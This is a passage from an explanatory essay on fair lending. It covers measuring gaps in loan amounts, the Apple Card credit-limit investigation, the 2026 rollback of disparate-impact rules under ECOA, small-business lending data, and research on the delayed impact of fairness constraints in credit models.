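Caro and colleagues reviewed regulations, enforcement actions and private lawsuits and found that nearly all of them measured disparities in approvals or prices. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency responsible for ECOA, and the Justice Department brought a case against the car lender Ally. Ally set a base rate for each borrower and let dealers add a markup. On average, Black borrowers paid markups 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar base rates,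 or about $58 more a year on a $20,000 balance. Similar cases followed against the financing arms of Honda and Toyota and against Fifth Third Bank. The mortgage cases that Caro and colleagues describe concerned denials, interest rates and fees.

Loan size has come up mainly as a reason for denials. In a 1994 joint policy statement, federal agencies gave the example of a lender that refused to make home loans below a minimum size, which could exclude minority applicants who had lower incomes or lived in areas with cheaper houses. Those applicants get no loan, so the harm can show up in approval rates. The agencies also told lenders not to vary the amount of credit because of an applicant's race or sex, but the statement included no way to measure whether they had.

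Regulators may have had practical reasons for this focus. Borrowers generally want a lower interest rate, so a higher one for the same risk is worse. A larger loan is not always better, and applicants differ in how much they want to borrow, so an investigator who finds unequal loan sizes has to account for demand before blaming the lender.

### The case for equal accuracy

Caro and colleagues criticize the focus on approval rates and prices for a different reason. A lender can equalize both while judging one group much less accurately than another. They imagine a lender that uses an excellent risk score for one group and tosses a coin for the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, half of whom would repay. With the score, the lender approves exactly the 50 people in the first group who would repay. With the coin, it approves about 50 people in the second group, but only about 25 of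 them would repay. The approval rates are about equal, but about half of the second group's good borrowers are refused and about 25 people get loans they will default on.

They call this differential validity and measure it mainly by the true positive rate, one of the two rates in equalized odds. That rate is 100 percent in the first group and 50 percent in the second. The coin exaggerates a real problem. Credit scores tend to be less accurate for members of minorities, and Caro and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the difference to their often shorter or thinner credit records.

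They find support in ECOA's statement of purpose, which calls for credit to be "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". They also argue that the focus on approval rates discourages lenders from using more accurate models that would widen the gap in approvals, even if those models would also find more good borrowers in a disadvantaged group.

One objection is that lenders already have a financial reason to predict repayment well. Caro and colleagues reply that this reason may be weak for a small group, because collecting better data on it costs more and earns less. A lender also doesn't bear the full loss to society when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Caro and colleagues acknowledge that making a model equally accurate for two groups can widen the gap in approvals, and that someone would have to estimate whether denied applicants would have repaid.

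This form of equal accuracy would still not account for loan amounts. In the $10,000 and $20,000 example, the lender approves 90 percent of repayers in both groups. Caro and colleagues define validity broadly enough to include loan terms, so a regulator could instead measure the share of the money requested by repayers that the lender granted. If the lender halved every loan to group B, this measure would reveal the difference, at 90 percent for group A and 45 percent for group B. But if the lender granted every approved loan in full, the share would be 90 percent for both groups and the $5 million gap would remain hidden.

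### A credit limit 20 times higher

The best-known United States dispute over credit amounts involved the Apple Card, whose applicants did not request a specific amount. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019. People applied on their iPhones, and the bank decided whether to approve them and set their credit limits, the most they could owe on the card at one time. In November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during marriage. One of Apple's founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

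The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. The Department reviewed several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also ran regressions on the bank's decisions about nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and concluded that there was no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact.

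The bank also explained its decision about each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit scores, income, existing debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records. One might be named on the mortgage and have several credit cards, while the other had a single card. Applicants could list a spouse's income, but they generally could not claim a spouse's credit record. Many card issuers let a customer add a spouse as an authorized user, but Apple Card did not at the time, so each spouse who wanted a card had to qualify separately.

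### How equal treatment can produce unequal average limits

The Department's finding is compatible with a large difference between women's and men's average limits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a card and the bank approves them all, giving a $12,000 limit to those with a long credit history and a $3,000 limit to those with a short one.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a long history | 60 | 40 |
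| Applicants with a short history | 40 | 60 |
| Limit with a long history | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Limit with a short history | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Average limit | $8,400 | $6,600 |

A regression that controls for credit history would show no difference between women and men, and the adverse impact ratio would be 1. The $1,800 gap comes entirely from the 20-percentage-point difference in the share of applicants with a long history, multiplied by the $9,000 that a long history adds to a credit limit. Card applicants don't request a particular sum, so the bank cannot attribute the gap to women asking for less.

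Whether the gap is fair depends partly on whether credit history measures the same thing for both sexes. Suppose 20 of the 60 women with short histories have spent years helping to pay a mortgage in their husbands' names, and are as likely to repay as people with long histories. If the bank recognized this, it would give those 20 the higher limit too, which would bring the number of women with that limit to 60 and close the gap. The regression would not reveal this problem, because it compares these women with men whose histories are equally short. Comparing true positive rates would not reveal it either, because the bank approved everyone. Someone would have to check whether women with short histories repay more reliably than men with short histories.

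Regulation B provides a partial remedy. When a lender considers credit history, an applicant can ask it to include a spouse's accounts if they accurately reflect the applicant's own creditworthiness. But the applicant has to know about this right, and someone who applies on a phone in a few minutes may not.

The dispute over which characteristics to control for extends beyond the Apple Card. Caro and colleagues note that raw comparisons can mislead when groups differ in creditworthiness, while controls can hide the effect of a challenged policy. For example, if the bank's weight on mortgage history causes the disparity, comparing people with the same mortgage history will not show it. The Department acknowledged that lawful factors such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit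 than white men.

The Department's review is good evidence that Goldman Sachs had no separate standard for women, because the sample was very large and the analysts had the bank's own data. But the Department did not publish women's and men's average limits, their approval rates, or the regression results. It also did not list the characteristics it controlled for, define "similar" outcomes, or give separate figures for married women, the group at the center of the complaints. Regulation B generally forbids card issuers to ask an applicant's sex, so analysts usually have to infer it, often from first names, and the Department did not explain how it did so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether women's limits were lower on average, or by how much.

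A Goldman Sachs program shows how a lender could narrow a gap in approvals without narrowing the gap in credit. For some months, the bank reconsidered certain applicants with little or no credit history by looking at their past purchases from Apple. It capped the limits of those it approved this way at $2,500. If women had used this route more often than men, their approval rate would have risen while their average limit fell. The bank ended the program after deciding that the purchase data did not improve its predictions.

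### When a lender must explain the amount

Customers who complained about their limits also wanted to know how they were set. The Department said that federal law requires lenders to explain denials, but not the amount or terms of credit they grant. This is accurate for a new card when the applicant hasn't requested an amount, but the rule for other credit is more complicated.

Under Regulation B, a lender that takes "adverse action" must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Adverse action includes refusing to lend substantially the amount requested, unless the lender offers a different amount and the applicant accepts it. If someone asks for $20,000 and the bank offers $5,000, the bank must explain the $15,000 difference only if the applicant turns the offer down.

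Refusing to raise an existing limit also counts as adverse action if the customer applied for the increase. An Apple Card customer could therefore have had a right to reasons for a refused increase but not for the original limit. At first, the bank made customers wait six months before requesting an increase, but it dropped this policy after the complaints.

Under the exception for accepted offers, a United States lender that withheld money mainly by reducing loans, as Vivacred did, would not have to explain most of its cuts, because the borrowers had accepted the smaller sums.

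### The end of the federal effects test

The legal basis for investigating unequal effects has weakened since the Apple Card case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact wherever possible. The CFPB proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B that November and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The amended regulation, in force since July 21, states that ECOA does not recognize the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

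The CFPB gave its reasons in the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the effects of an action, and the CFPB found no such wording in ECOA. The Federal Reserve Board had relied on reports by congressional committees, which the CFPB considered less important than the text of the law. The CFPB also worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies and discourage them from trying cheaper or better methods.

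Supporters of the change added that lenders already want to lend to everyone who will repay, and that the ban on disparate treatment still stops lenders from deliberately using a neutral-looking factor as a proxy for race or sex. Some complained that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and most came from individuals. Opponents argued that the phrase "on the basis of" in ECOA can cover effects as well as intentions. They also cited the law's provision on punitive damages, under which courts consider whether a violation was intentional. This would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The provision is not decisive, however, because a lender can also violate ECOA's procedural rules by accident. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices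 and follow *Griggs*.

They argued on practical grounds that intent is hard to prove, especially when a complex model makes the decision. This matters particularly for loan amounts, because a loan officer who offers a woman less than a man for an identical application commits disparate treatment, which remains illegal, while a formula that gives women lower limits because of how it weighs mortgage history would usually have to be challenged as disparate impact.

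Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that help lenders test their models for bias sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second lawsuit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

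Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and the CFPB's rule does not change that law, which covers mortgages. Several states have also kept or strengthened their own protections:

- New Jersey adopted a rule in December 2025 confirming that its discrimination law covers disparate impact, according to Jaworski and Bernstein (2026), in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*.
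- Illinois created a state disparate-impact claim for credit decisions, which Consumer Finance Monitor described in *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026).
- New York's financial regulator warned the lenders it supervises that they must still consider disparate impact, as Culhane reported in *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains in Effect*.

A similar effort stalled in Delaware, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association for lenders. New York could still investigate a card like Apple's for disparate impact, but a customer in a state without its own disparate-impact law would have to rely on the courts to accept the claim under ECOA.

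### Which amounts the official data record

Checking for a gap in loan sums requires data on both the amounts requested and the amounts lent. The public register of United States mortgage applications gives only one amount per application, which is the loan amount if the lender made the loan and the requested amount if it denied the application. When an applicant asks for $300,000 and accepts $250,000, the lender reports $250,000, so the register doesn't show the reduction. Outsiders can use the register to calculate credit per applicant by sex or race, but they can't accurately calculate the share of requested money granted, which would look too high wherever lenders had reduced loans. The public register also omits credit scores, so outsiders can't repeat the New York regulator's comparison of people with equivalent credit characteristics.

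The planned data on small-business lending would be better for this purpose. In section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required lenders to report the amount each business applied for, the amount they approved, and the race, ethnicity and sex of the business's main owners. In 2023 the CFPB issued rules for collecting the data, but lenders challenged them in court and the Bureau repeatedly postponed the deadline.

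On May 1, 2026, the CFPB published a narrower version, also titled *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It keeps the items that Congress listed, so both amounts remain. The table lists the main changes.

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 small-business loans a year | At least 1,000 a year |
| Businesses covered | Revenue up to $5 million | Revenue up to $1 million |
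| Loans of $1,000 or less | Included | Excluded |
| Farm loans and merchant cash advances | Included | Excluded |
| Interest rates, fees and reasons for denial | Included | Excluded |

A merchant cash advance is a lump sum that a business repays with a share of its future sales. The new rule covers about 280 lenders instead of about 2,500, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Because these are the largest lenders, the CFPB expects to capture 92 to 93 percent of small-business loan volume, according to FBT Gibbons's *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule*.

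The CFPB argued that starting with fewer lenders and fewer questions would improve the quality of the data and avoid disrupting small-business credit. It pointed out that the mortgage register also began with a short list of questions in the 1970s and grew over time. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026), written for lenders, notes that dropping the questions about prices and reasons for denial reduces lenders' exposure to discrimination claims. Critics can object to the change for the same reason, since Congress wanted the data partly to help enforce fair-lending law.

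The narrower rule sacrifices less information about loan amounts than about prices. An analyst could still see whether women who asked for $50,000 received less than men who asked for the same sum. But the data would not show whether the difference reflected the applicants' credit records, and the CFPB warns that such figures alone generally cannot establish whether a lender broke the law. United States lenders would also not have to report loans as small as Vivacred's, which were typically worth a few hundred dollars.

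Lenders must comply from January 1, 2028. The CFPB has not decided how much of the data to publish and expects to propose a policy after collecting the first year's reports, so the public is unlikely to see the amounts before 2029.

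## When a loan leaves the borrower worse off

Credit per applicant counts every dollar lent as a gain for the borrower, but a loan is also a debt. Someone who borrows $10,000 to open a shop that fails still owes $10,000 plus interest, and will find it harder to borrow again. A group that receives more loans, or larger ones, can therefore end up worse off if enough of its members default.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) formalized this argument in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They assumed that an applicant's credit score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default. Under that assumption, requiring either approval parity or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some cases the group does worse than it would with a lender that cared only about profit.

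### Two break-even points

In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. With p for the chance of repayment, the expected change in the score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above two thirds. The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits on average when p is above 4/5, or 80 percent. If a default costs ten times as much, it needs 10/11, or about 91 percent.

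The first of these banks should expect to lose money on a loan to someone with a 75 percent chance of repaying, even though the loan would raise the borrower's score on average. At 60 percent, the bank should expect to lose money and the borrower should expect a lower score. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always more cautious than the borrower, because it risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. Under that assumption, a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score.

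Some lenders may not fit the assumption. A car lender that recovers most of its money by repossessing the car might lose only as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It would then break even on borrowers with a 50 percent chance of repaying, and could profit from loans that it should expect to lower the borrowers' credit scores.

The borrower's break-even point also depends on the 75 points gained by repaying and the 150 lost by defaulting, which are modeling choices, not estimates. If repayment added only 37.5 points, the borrower would need an 80 percent chance of repaying to break even. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates lending with scores that move up or down by one step, which puts the break-even point at 50 percent.

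### The outcome curve

A bank that approves applicants in order of their scores lends first to the people most likely to repay. Those loans raise the group's average score, but each further approval goes to someone riskier, and eventually additional loans lower the average. Liu and colleagues plot the change in average score against the share of the group approved, and call the graph the outcome curve.

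The table shows the curve for an invented group of 100 people, with 20 at each of five repayment probabilities. The last column gives the average for the whole group, including people without a loan, whose scores stay the same.

| Approval rate | Chance of repayment among the last 20 approved | Expected change for each of them | Average change in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
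| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 |

A bank that breaks even at 80 percent maximizes its profit by approving only the first 20 people. The group would gain most if the bank approved 40. At approval rates from 20 to 50 percent, the group does at least as well as it would with the profit-maximizing bank. Between 50 and about 82 percent, it still gains but by less than it would with that bank, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above about 82 percent, its average score falls, which they call active harm. A fairness rule that doubled this group's approval rate to 40 percent would therefore raise its average score, but one that raised the rate to 90 percent would lower it.

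They also suggest skipping the fairness measures and directly maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the table, that means approving 40 people if the bank can afford to lose on the second 20 loans what it earned on the first 20.

### When a fairness rule lends too much or too little

Under approval parity, the bank raises the shared approval rate until the expected profit on the next borrower in each group, averaged by group size, is zero. If the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80 percent chance of repayment, those two borrowers' chances must average 80 percent, weighted the same way.

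Suppose the last person the bank approves in the advantaged group has an 85 percent chance of repaying. If the groups are the same size, the last person approved in the disadvantaged group has a 75 percent chance, and the loan still benefits the borrower on average. If the disadvantaged group is only 18 percent of the population, that chance drops to about 57 percent. The bank tolerates bad loans to a small group because they cost little compared with its profits on the larger group.

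Liu and colleagues prove more generally that approval parity causes active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population and its average score would fall if the bank approved it at the rate most profitable for the other group.

Equalizing true positive rates can lead to overlending in a similar way, but it can also reduce lending to the group it is meant to help. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. It approves 27 of the 30 applicants who would repay in the disadvantaged group, 64 of the 80 who would repay in the other, and nobody else. The disadvantaged group has the lower approval rate, 27 percent against 64, but the higher true positive rate, 90 percent against 80. To equalize the true positive rates at the least cost, the bank would refuse some applicants in the disadvantaged group who would repay.

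Liu and colleagues found some settings where approval parity harms the disadvantaged group and equal true positive rates help it, and others where the reverse happens. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted downward, equal true positive rates are usually the more cautious rule.

### The simulation on credit scores

To see which case applied in practice, the simulation used 301,536 credit scores from the Federal Reserve's 2003 data. It compared Black Americans, set at 18 percent of the population, with non-Hispanic white Americans, set at 82 percent. People counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. The simulated bank could set a different threshold for each group, a practice that might face a legal challenge in the United States.

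When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. Requiring equal true positive rates and maximizing profit changed that score by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it.

Approval parity was safer with the more cautious bank because that bank approves fewer people in both groups. Its last borrowers must have a weighted average chance of repayment of 91 percent instead of 80, which keeps the shared approval rate below the point where the Black group's average would fall.

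A fairness rule that raises approvals is more likely to help a group whose scores the bank underestimates, because the bank lends that group too little to begin with. The women in the credit card example, whose records did not show the mortgages they had helped to pay, would be such a group. The result is therefore not a general case against fairness rules.

### Why the larger loan can be the worse one

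Liu and colleagues' model has no loan amounts. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 10 percent of its amount to the borrower and a default costs the borrower 20 percent, which keeps the ratio of 75 to 150. For a loan of L dollars, the expected benefit is

0.1 × L × (3p − 2).

Now let the same borrower's chance of repayment fall by 2 percentage points for each additional $1,000.

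| Loan | Chance of repayment | Gain if repaid | Loss after a default | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | $1,000 | $2,000 | +$700 |
| $15,000 | 80% | $1,500 | $3,000 | +$600 |
| $20,000 | 70% | $2,000 | $4,000 | +$200 |
| $25,000 | 60% | $2,500 | $5,000 | −$500 |

The $20,000 loan has less than a third of the expected benefit of the $10,000 loan. Doubling the loan would help this borrower only if the chance of repayment stayed above about 78 percent.

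This does not settle the earlier example, in which group A's applicants asked for $10,000 and group B's for $20,000. In both groups, 90 percent of approved applicants repaid, so by the same formula group B's borrowers would gain $1,400 each on average, twice as much as group A's. The larger loans would be worth less to borrowers than the smaller ones only if a default on $20,000 cost the borrower more than $11,000 instead of $4,000. That could happen if defaulting on the larger loan, but not the smaller one, could make someone lose a home or a business.

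There is evidence that larger loans can raise the risk of default. Adams, Einav and Levin (2007), in *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, studied a company that sold cars on credit to people with poor credit records, and found that default rates rose significantly with loan size. People who ask for larger loans may be riskier to begin with, but Adams and colleagues attribute at least part of the pattern to moral hazard, meaning that a larger debt itself makes a borrower more likely to stop paying. They see this as a reason for lenders to cap loans.

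A cap on loan size can also hurt borrowers, because someone whose loan is too small for its purpose still has to repay it. Vivacred had higher losses on clients whose requests it had cut further, which is consistent with this, though those clients may have been riskier anyway. In *Regulation on the Margin*, Anders and Skiba (2022) studied online payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay from their next paycheck. State limits on loan size interact with lenders' own rules, so similar customers receive different offers. They found that the customers had very little access to other credit and that larger payday loans may ease their credit problems.

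The best loan size for a borrower can therefore be larger or smaller than what the lender offers. A gap in credit per applicant shows which group received more money, but which group was better served depends on how repayment and benefit change with the loan amount.

### What a credit score leaves out

A credit score is a narrow measure of welfare because it summarizes how likely someone is to repay, not what they did with the money. A person who borrows for an urgent operation and later defaults may still be glad to have had the loan. An average also hides the spread of results. In the outcome-curve example, one in ten of the safest borrowers defaults and loses 150 points, even though the loan was a reasonable risk.

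Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves scores unchanged on average. They acknowledge that a denied application can lower a score, but consider the effect small compared with that of a default. *FairSense* (2025) points out that people who are turned down may apply to several other lenders, and that each credit check can reduce their scores further.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, kept the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting, but in some simulations they also took 50 points from everyone the bank refused. An applicant whose chance of repaying is p would then expect a better score with a loan than without one whenever 225p − 150 is above −50, or p is above about 44 percent. Someone with an even chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average by borrowing and 50 by being refused. Many of the loans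 that count as harmful in the original model would do less harm than a refusal in this one.

### Fairer by the measure, with fewer approvals

A fairness rule can leave people worse off even if every approval is good for them. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) defines a group's welfare as the share of its members who receive a favorable decision. It studies support vector machines, classifiers that separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary, and limits how strongly group membership can be related to a person's distance from that boundary. This is a convenient substitute for directly limiting the gap in decisions between groups.

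They then tightened the limit in small steps. Some of these steps changed no decisions, although the classifier fit the data less well. Others switched people near the boundary from "yes" to "no". Hu and Chen prove that a stricter limit can leave both groups with fewer favorable decisions and the decision maker worse off. Someone who always prefers the "fairer" classifier will therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for everyone involved.

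This is possible because a smaller gap between the groups counts as an improvement under the rule, regardless of how well either group does. If approval rates fell from 50 and 40 percent to 45 and 38 percent, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, even though both groups would get fewer loans.

The result shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in lending. Hu and Chen tested their method on the Adult income data, not on loan data. Their definition of welfare also conflicts with the delayed-impact model, since some people who lose approvals might have defaulted and been better off without the loan.

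*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* describes another way a rule could hurt everyone, which Fu and colleagues identified in 2022. A lender that must equalize its impact on two groups may have less reason to invest in an accurate model, and this can hurt the protected group as well as the other.

### More than one round of lending

The original model covers only one round of lending, but people who repay or default may apply again. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes a Google simulation toolkit that repeats the lending decision many times. In the simulation, a bank that equalized true positive rates at each step gave the disadvantaged group many more loans than a profit-maximizing bank did. But the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider, so whether the disadvantaged group was better off depends on whether one looks at its loans or its scores.

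Srinivasan also reports that true positive rates can be equal at every step and still differ overall. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of the repayers who apply from each group in the first year and 90 percent in the second. If 20 of group A's 100 repayers apply in the first year and 80 in the second, the bank approves 82 of them. If 80 of group B's 100 repayers apply in the first year and 20 in the second, it approves 58.

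Later simulations also show that narrowing the approval gap does not necessarily close the financial gap. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated several cycles of lending to synthetic applicants. A fairness-adjusted model brought approval rates closer together over those cycles, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without the adjustment.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with men wealthier at the start and past approvals and wealth affecting who applied next. A lender trained to equalize true positive rates soon did so, then behaved much like one that only maximized profit. Men applied about four times as often as women, received four times as many loans per person and gained about four times as much wealth. When Palit and colleagues instead penalized the lender for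 the gap in average wealth, the two groups gained almost equally and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

In that simulation, however, repaying a loan adds to a borrower's wealth and defaulting leaves it unchanged, so more lending cannot hurt the borrower. The simulation shows how equal error rates can coexist with a growing gap in credit and wealth, but it cannot show whether closing the gap would push some people into harmful debt.

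Valdrighi and colleagues include that harm and still find cases where a fairer policy helps the bank as well. Their bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 83 percent. Lending to someone just below that point costs the bank very little. If the borrower repays, they return as a safer customer, and if they default, the bank can refuse them next time. In the simulation with a 50-point penalty for refusal, a bank that lowered its threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, without changing its threshold for white applicants, did better in the next round than one that had maximized profit. The comparison covers only that next round, so it leaves out what the bank lost on the extra loans in the first round.

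The advantage disappeared when the bank narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, who made up 88 percent of the population. How a lender reaches parity can therefore affect its later profits as much as whether it does.

A bank's results can also improve because its borrowers are doing worse. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raised a score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As the bank approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying a future loan fell, but the bank's decisions became more accurate because many of the new borrowers defaulted, and the bank correctly refused them when they applied again.

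## Other measures of fair lending and the dispute over them

Some fairness measures account for loan amounts, but they give conflicting results for the lender whose applicants asked for $10,000 each in one group and $20,000 each in the other. The lender approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group and granted every approved loan in full.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
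| Credit per applicant (equal funding) | $5,000 | $10,000 | Fails |
| Share of requested money granted | 50% | 50% | Passes |
| Share of applicants who get a $10,000 loan | 50% | 0% | Fails |
| Share of applicants who get a $20,000 loan | 0% | 50% | Fails |
| Approval rate among people with equal requests | No match in B | No match in A | Passes by default |
| Average benefit, if it grows with the square root of the loan | 50 | 71 | Fails by less |

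### Equal funding and the share of requested money

Equal funding does not account for how much people requested. To reach it while granting loans in full, the lender could cut group B's approvals from 500 to 250. The adverse impact ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5, below the four-fifths threshold, and the lender could face a complaint that it excludes group B. If it picked the 250 people to turn away at random from those it had approved, about 225 of them would have repaid. The lender could instead halve the size of each group B loan, which would keep the ratio at 1. Either way, group B would receive 25 percent of the money it requested, compared with 50 percent for group A.

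The share of requested money granted is more useful than credit per applicant for judging how a lender responds to applications. At Vivacred, women's credit per applicant was 79 percent of men's. This is the product of two ratios: women requested 82 percent as much as men, and the share of their requests that was granted was 96 percent of the men's share (67.5 percent against 70.4 percent). The lender directly controlled only the second ratio, which is much closer to 1.

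However, the share granted also rises when people ask for less. If returning women at Vivacred requested less because they had learned to expect little, they would appear to be treated better. Padding a request lowers the share. Someone who needs $10,000, asks for $12,500 and gets $10,000 has received only 80 percent of the request.

The result also depends on whether an auditor averages over money or over people. In the earlier example of a lender with perfect foresight, one group received 65 percent of the money it requested and the other 35 percent. But in both groups half the applicants received everything they asked for and half received nothing, so the average of the applicants' individual shares was 50 percent in each group.

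### Parity within loan tiers

Grazioso and colleagues extend approval parity to a bank with three products: a micro-loan, standard credit and a premium line. The same share of each group's applicants must be in each tier, so if 15 percent of one group get the premium line, 15 percent of every other group must get it too. They report the largest gap between groups in any tier. For the $10,000 and $20,000 loans, that gap is 50 percentage points, but it falls to zero if an auditor merges the two tiers into "approved".

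They tested the effect of such merging on the Adult data, after sorting people into three classes by income and education. The largest gap between women and men in the model's predictions was 32 percentage points. When they compared the class with low income and little education with everyone else, the gap was 5 points. Across their experiments, merging usually made disparities look smaller, by as much as 40 points, and occasionally made them look larger.

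Groups can have equal shares in every tier and still receive unequal amounts. If a single tier covered loans from $10,000 to $20,000, the lender in the example would pass. With equal shares, the gap in credit per applicant can be as large as the approval rate times the width of the widest tier. Here that is 0.5 × $10,000, or $5,000, which equals the lender's actual gap. Narrower tiers would reduce the largest possible gap. Grazioso and colleagues leave measures for continuous amounts to future work.

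When base rates differ, a lender with a useful score cannot meet both approval parity and equalized odds if it can only approve or deny. Offering loans in tiers sometimes makes it possible to meet both, because there are then three or more outcomes. Suppose 20 percent of group A could repay a premium line and 40 percent could repay only a micro-loan, while in group B the percentages are reversed. A lender that cannot tell these two kinds of borrower apart will give them the same mix of tiers. The two groups then have equal shares of their members in every tier, and people with the same ability to repay have the same chance of each tier whichever group they are in. But the lender achieves this only because it cannot detect the one difference between the groups, and some people who could repay a premium line get a micro-loan.

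An auditor can also limit the comparison of tiers to people with similar incomes. If everyone in group A earns $40,000 and everyone in group B earns $80,000, there is nobody to compare, and the lender passes by default. If everyone earns $60,000, the lender passes a comparison of approval rates but fails a comparison of tiers. Grazioso and colleagues stress that choosing income as a control is a moral judgment. They liken it to the justification European Union law requires for a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a practice must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

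### What the money is worth to the borrower

A second $10,000 may help a borrower less than the first. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, allow for this by averaging a power of each person's outcome, such as its square root, so a gain counts for less the more a person already has.

If benefit is measured as the square root of the loan amount, a $10,000 loan has a value of 100 and a $20,000 loan about 141, so group B's advantage shrinks from a ratio of 2 to about 1.41. To equalize average benefit through refusals alone, the lender would cut group B's approvals to about 354. If it cut them to 250, as equal funding requires, group B's average benefit would fall to about 35, below group A's 50.

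The square root is an assumption about how benefit grows with loan size, and other assumptions give different results. If the benefit depends on the size of the loan relative to the borrower's income, a $10,000 loan to someone who earns $40,000 is worth as much as a $20,000 loan to someone who earns $80,000, and the two groups benefit equally.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* proposes comparing how much rejected applicants would have to change to win approval. By this measure, group B can even be worse off. Suppose the lender caps loans at a quarter of annual income. Someone in group A who earns $36,000 and requests $10,000 needs another $4,000 of income, while someone in group B who earns $72,000 and requests $20,000 needs another $8,000. The effort is twice as great in group B when measured in dollars, but the same as a percentage of income.

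### Equal loans and equal results

None of these measures covers what happens to borrowers after they receive the money. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes fairness in allocation, where groups receive a resource at equal rates, from fairness in outcomes, where they end up equally well off. Its main case is housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where a committee of the city's homelessness authority reported in 2018 that Black people seemed to get housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

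Jo and colleagues prove that a policy can rarely achieve both kinds of fairness. If a share t of each group receives the resource, outcomes are equal only when

t × (benefit to the worse-off group − benefit to the better-off group) = the gap in outcomes without the resource.

Suppose that without a loan, 40 percent of group A's businesses and 60 percent of group B's would survive for two years, and that a loan raises any business's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If the lender approves half of each group, 50 percent of group A's businesses and 70 percent of group B's survive. Approving half of each group would close the gap only if a loan helped group A's businesses by 40 points more than group B's. With the same 20-point benefit for everyone, the lender would have to approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which brings both survival rates to 60 percent.

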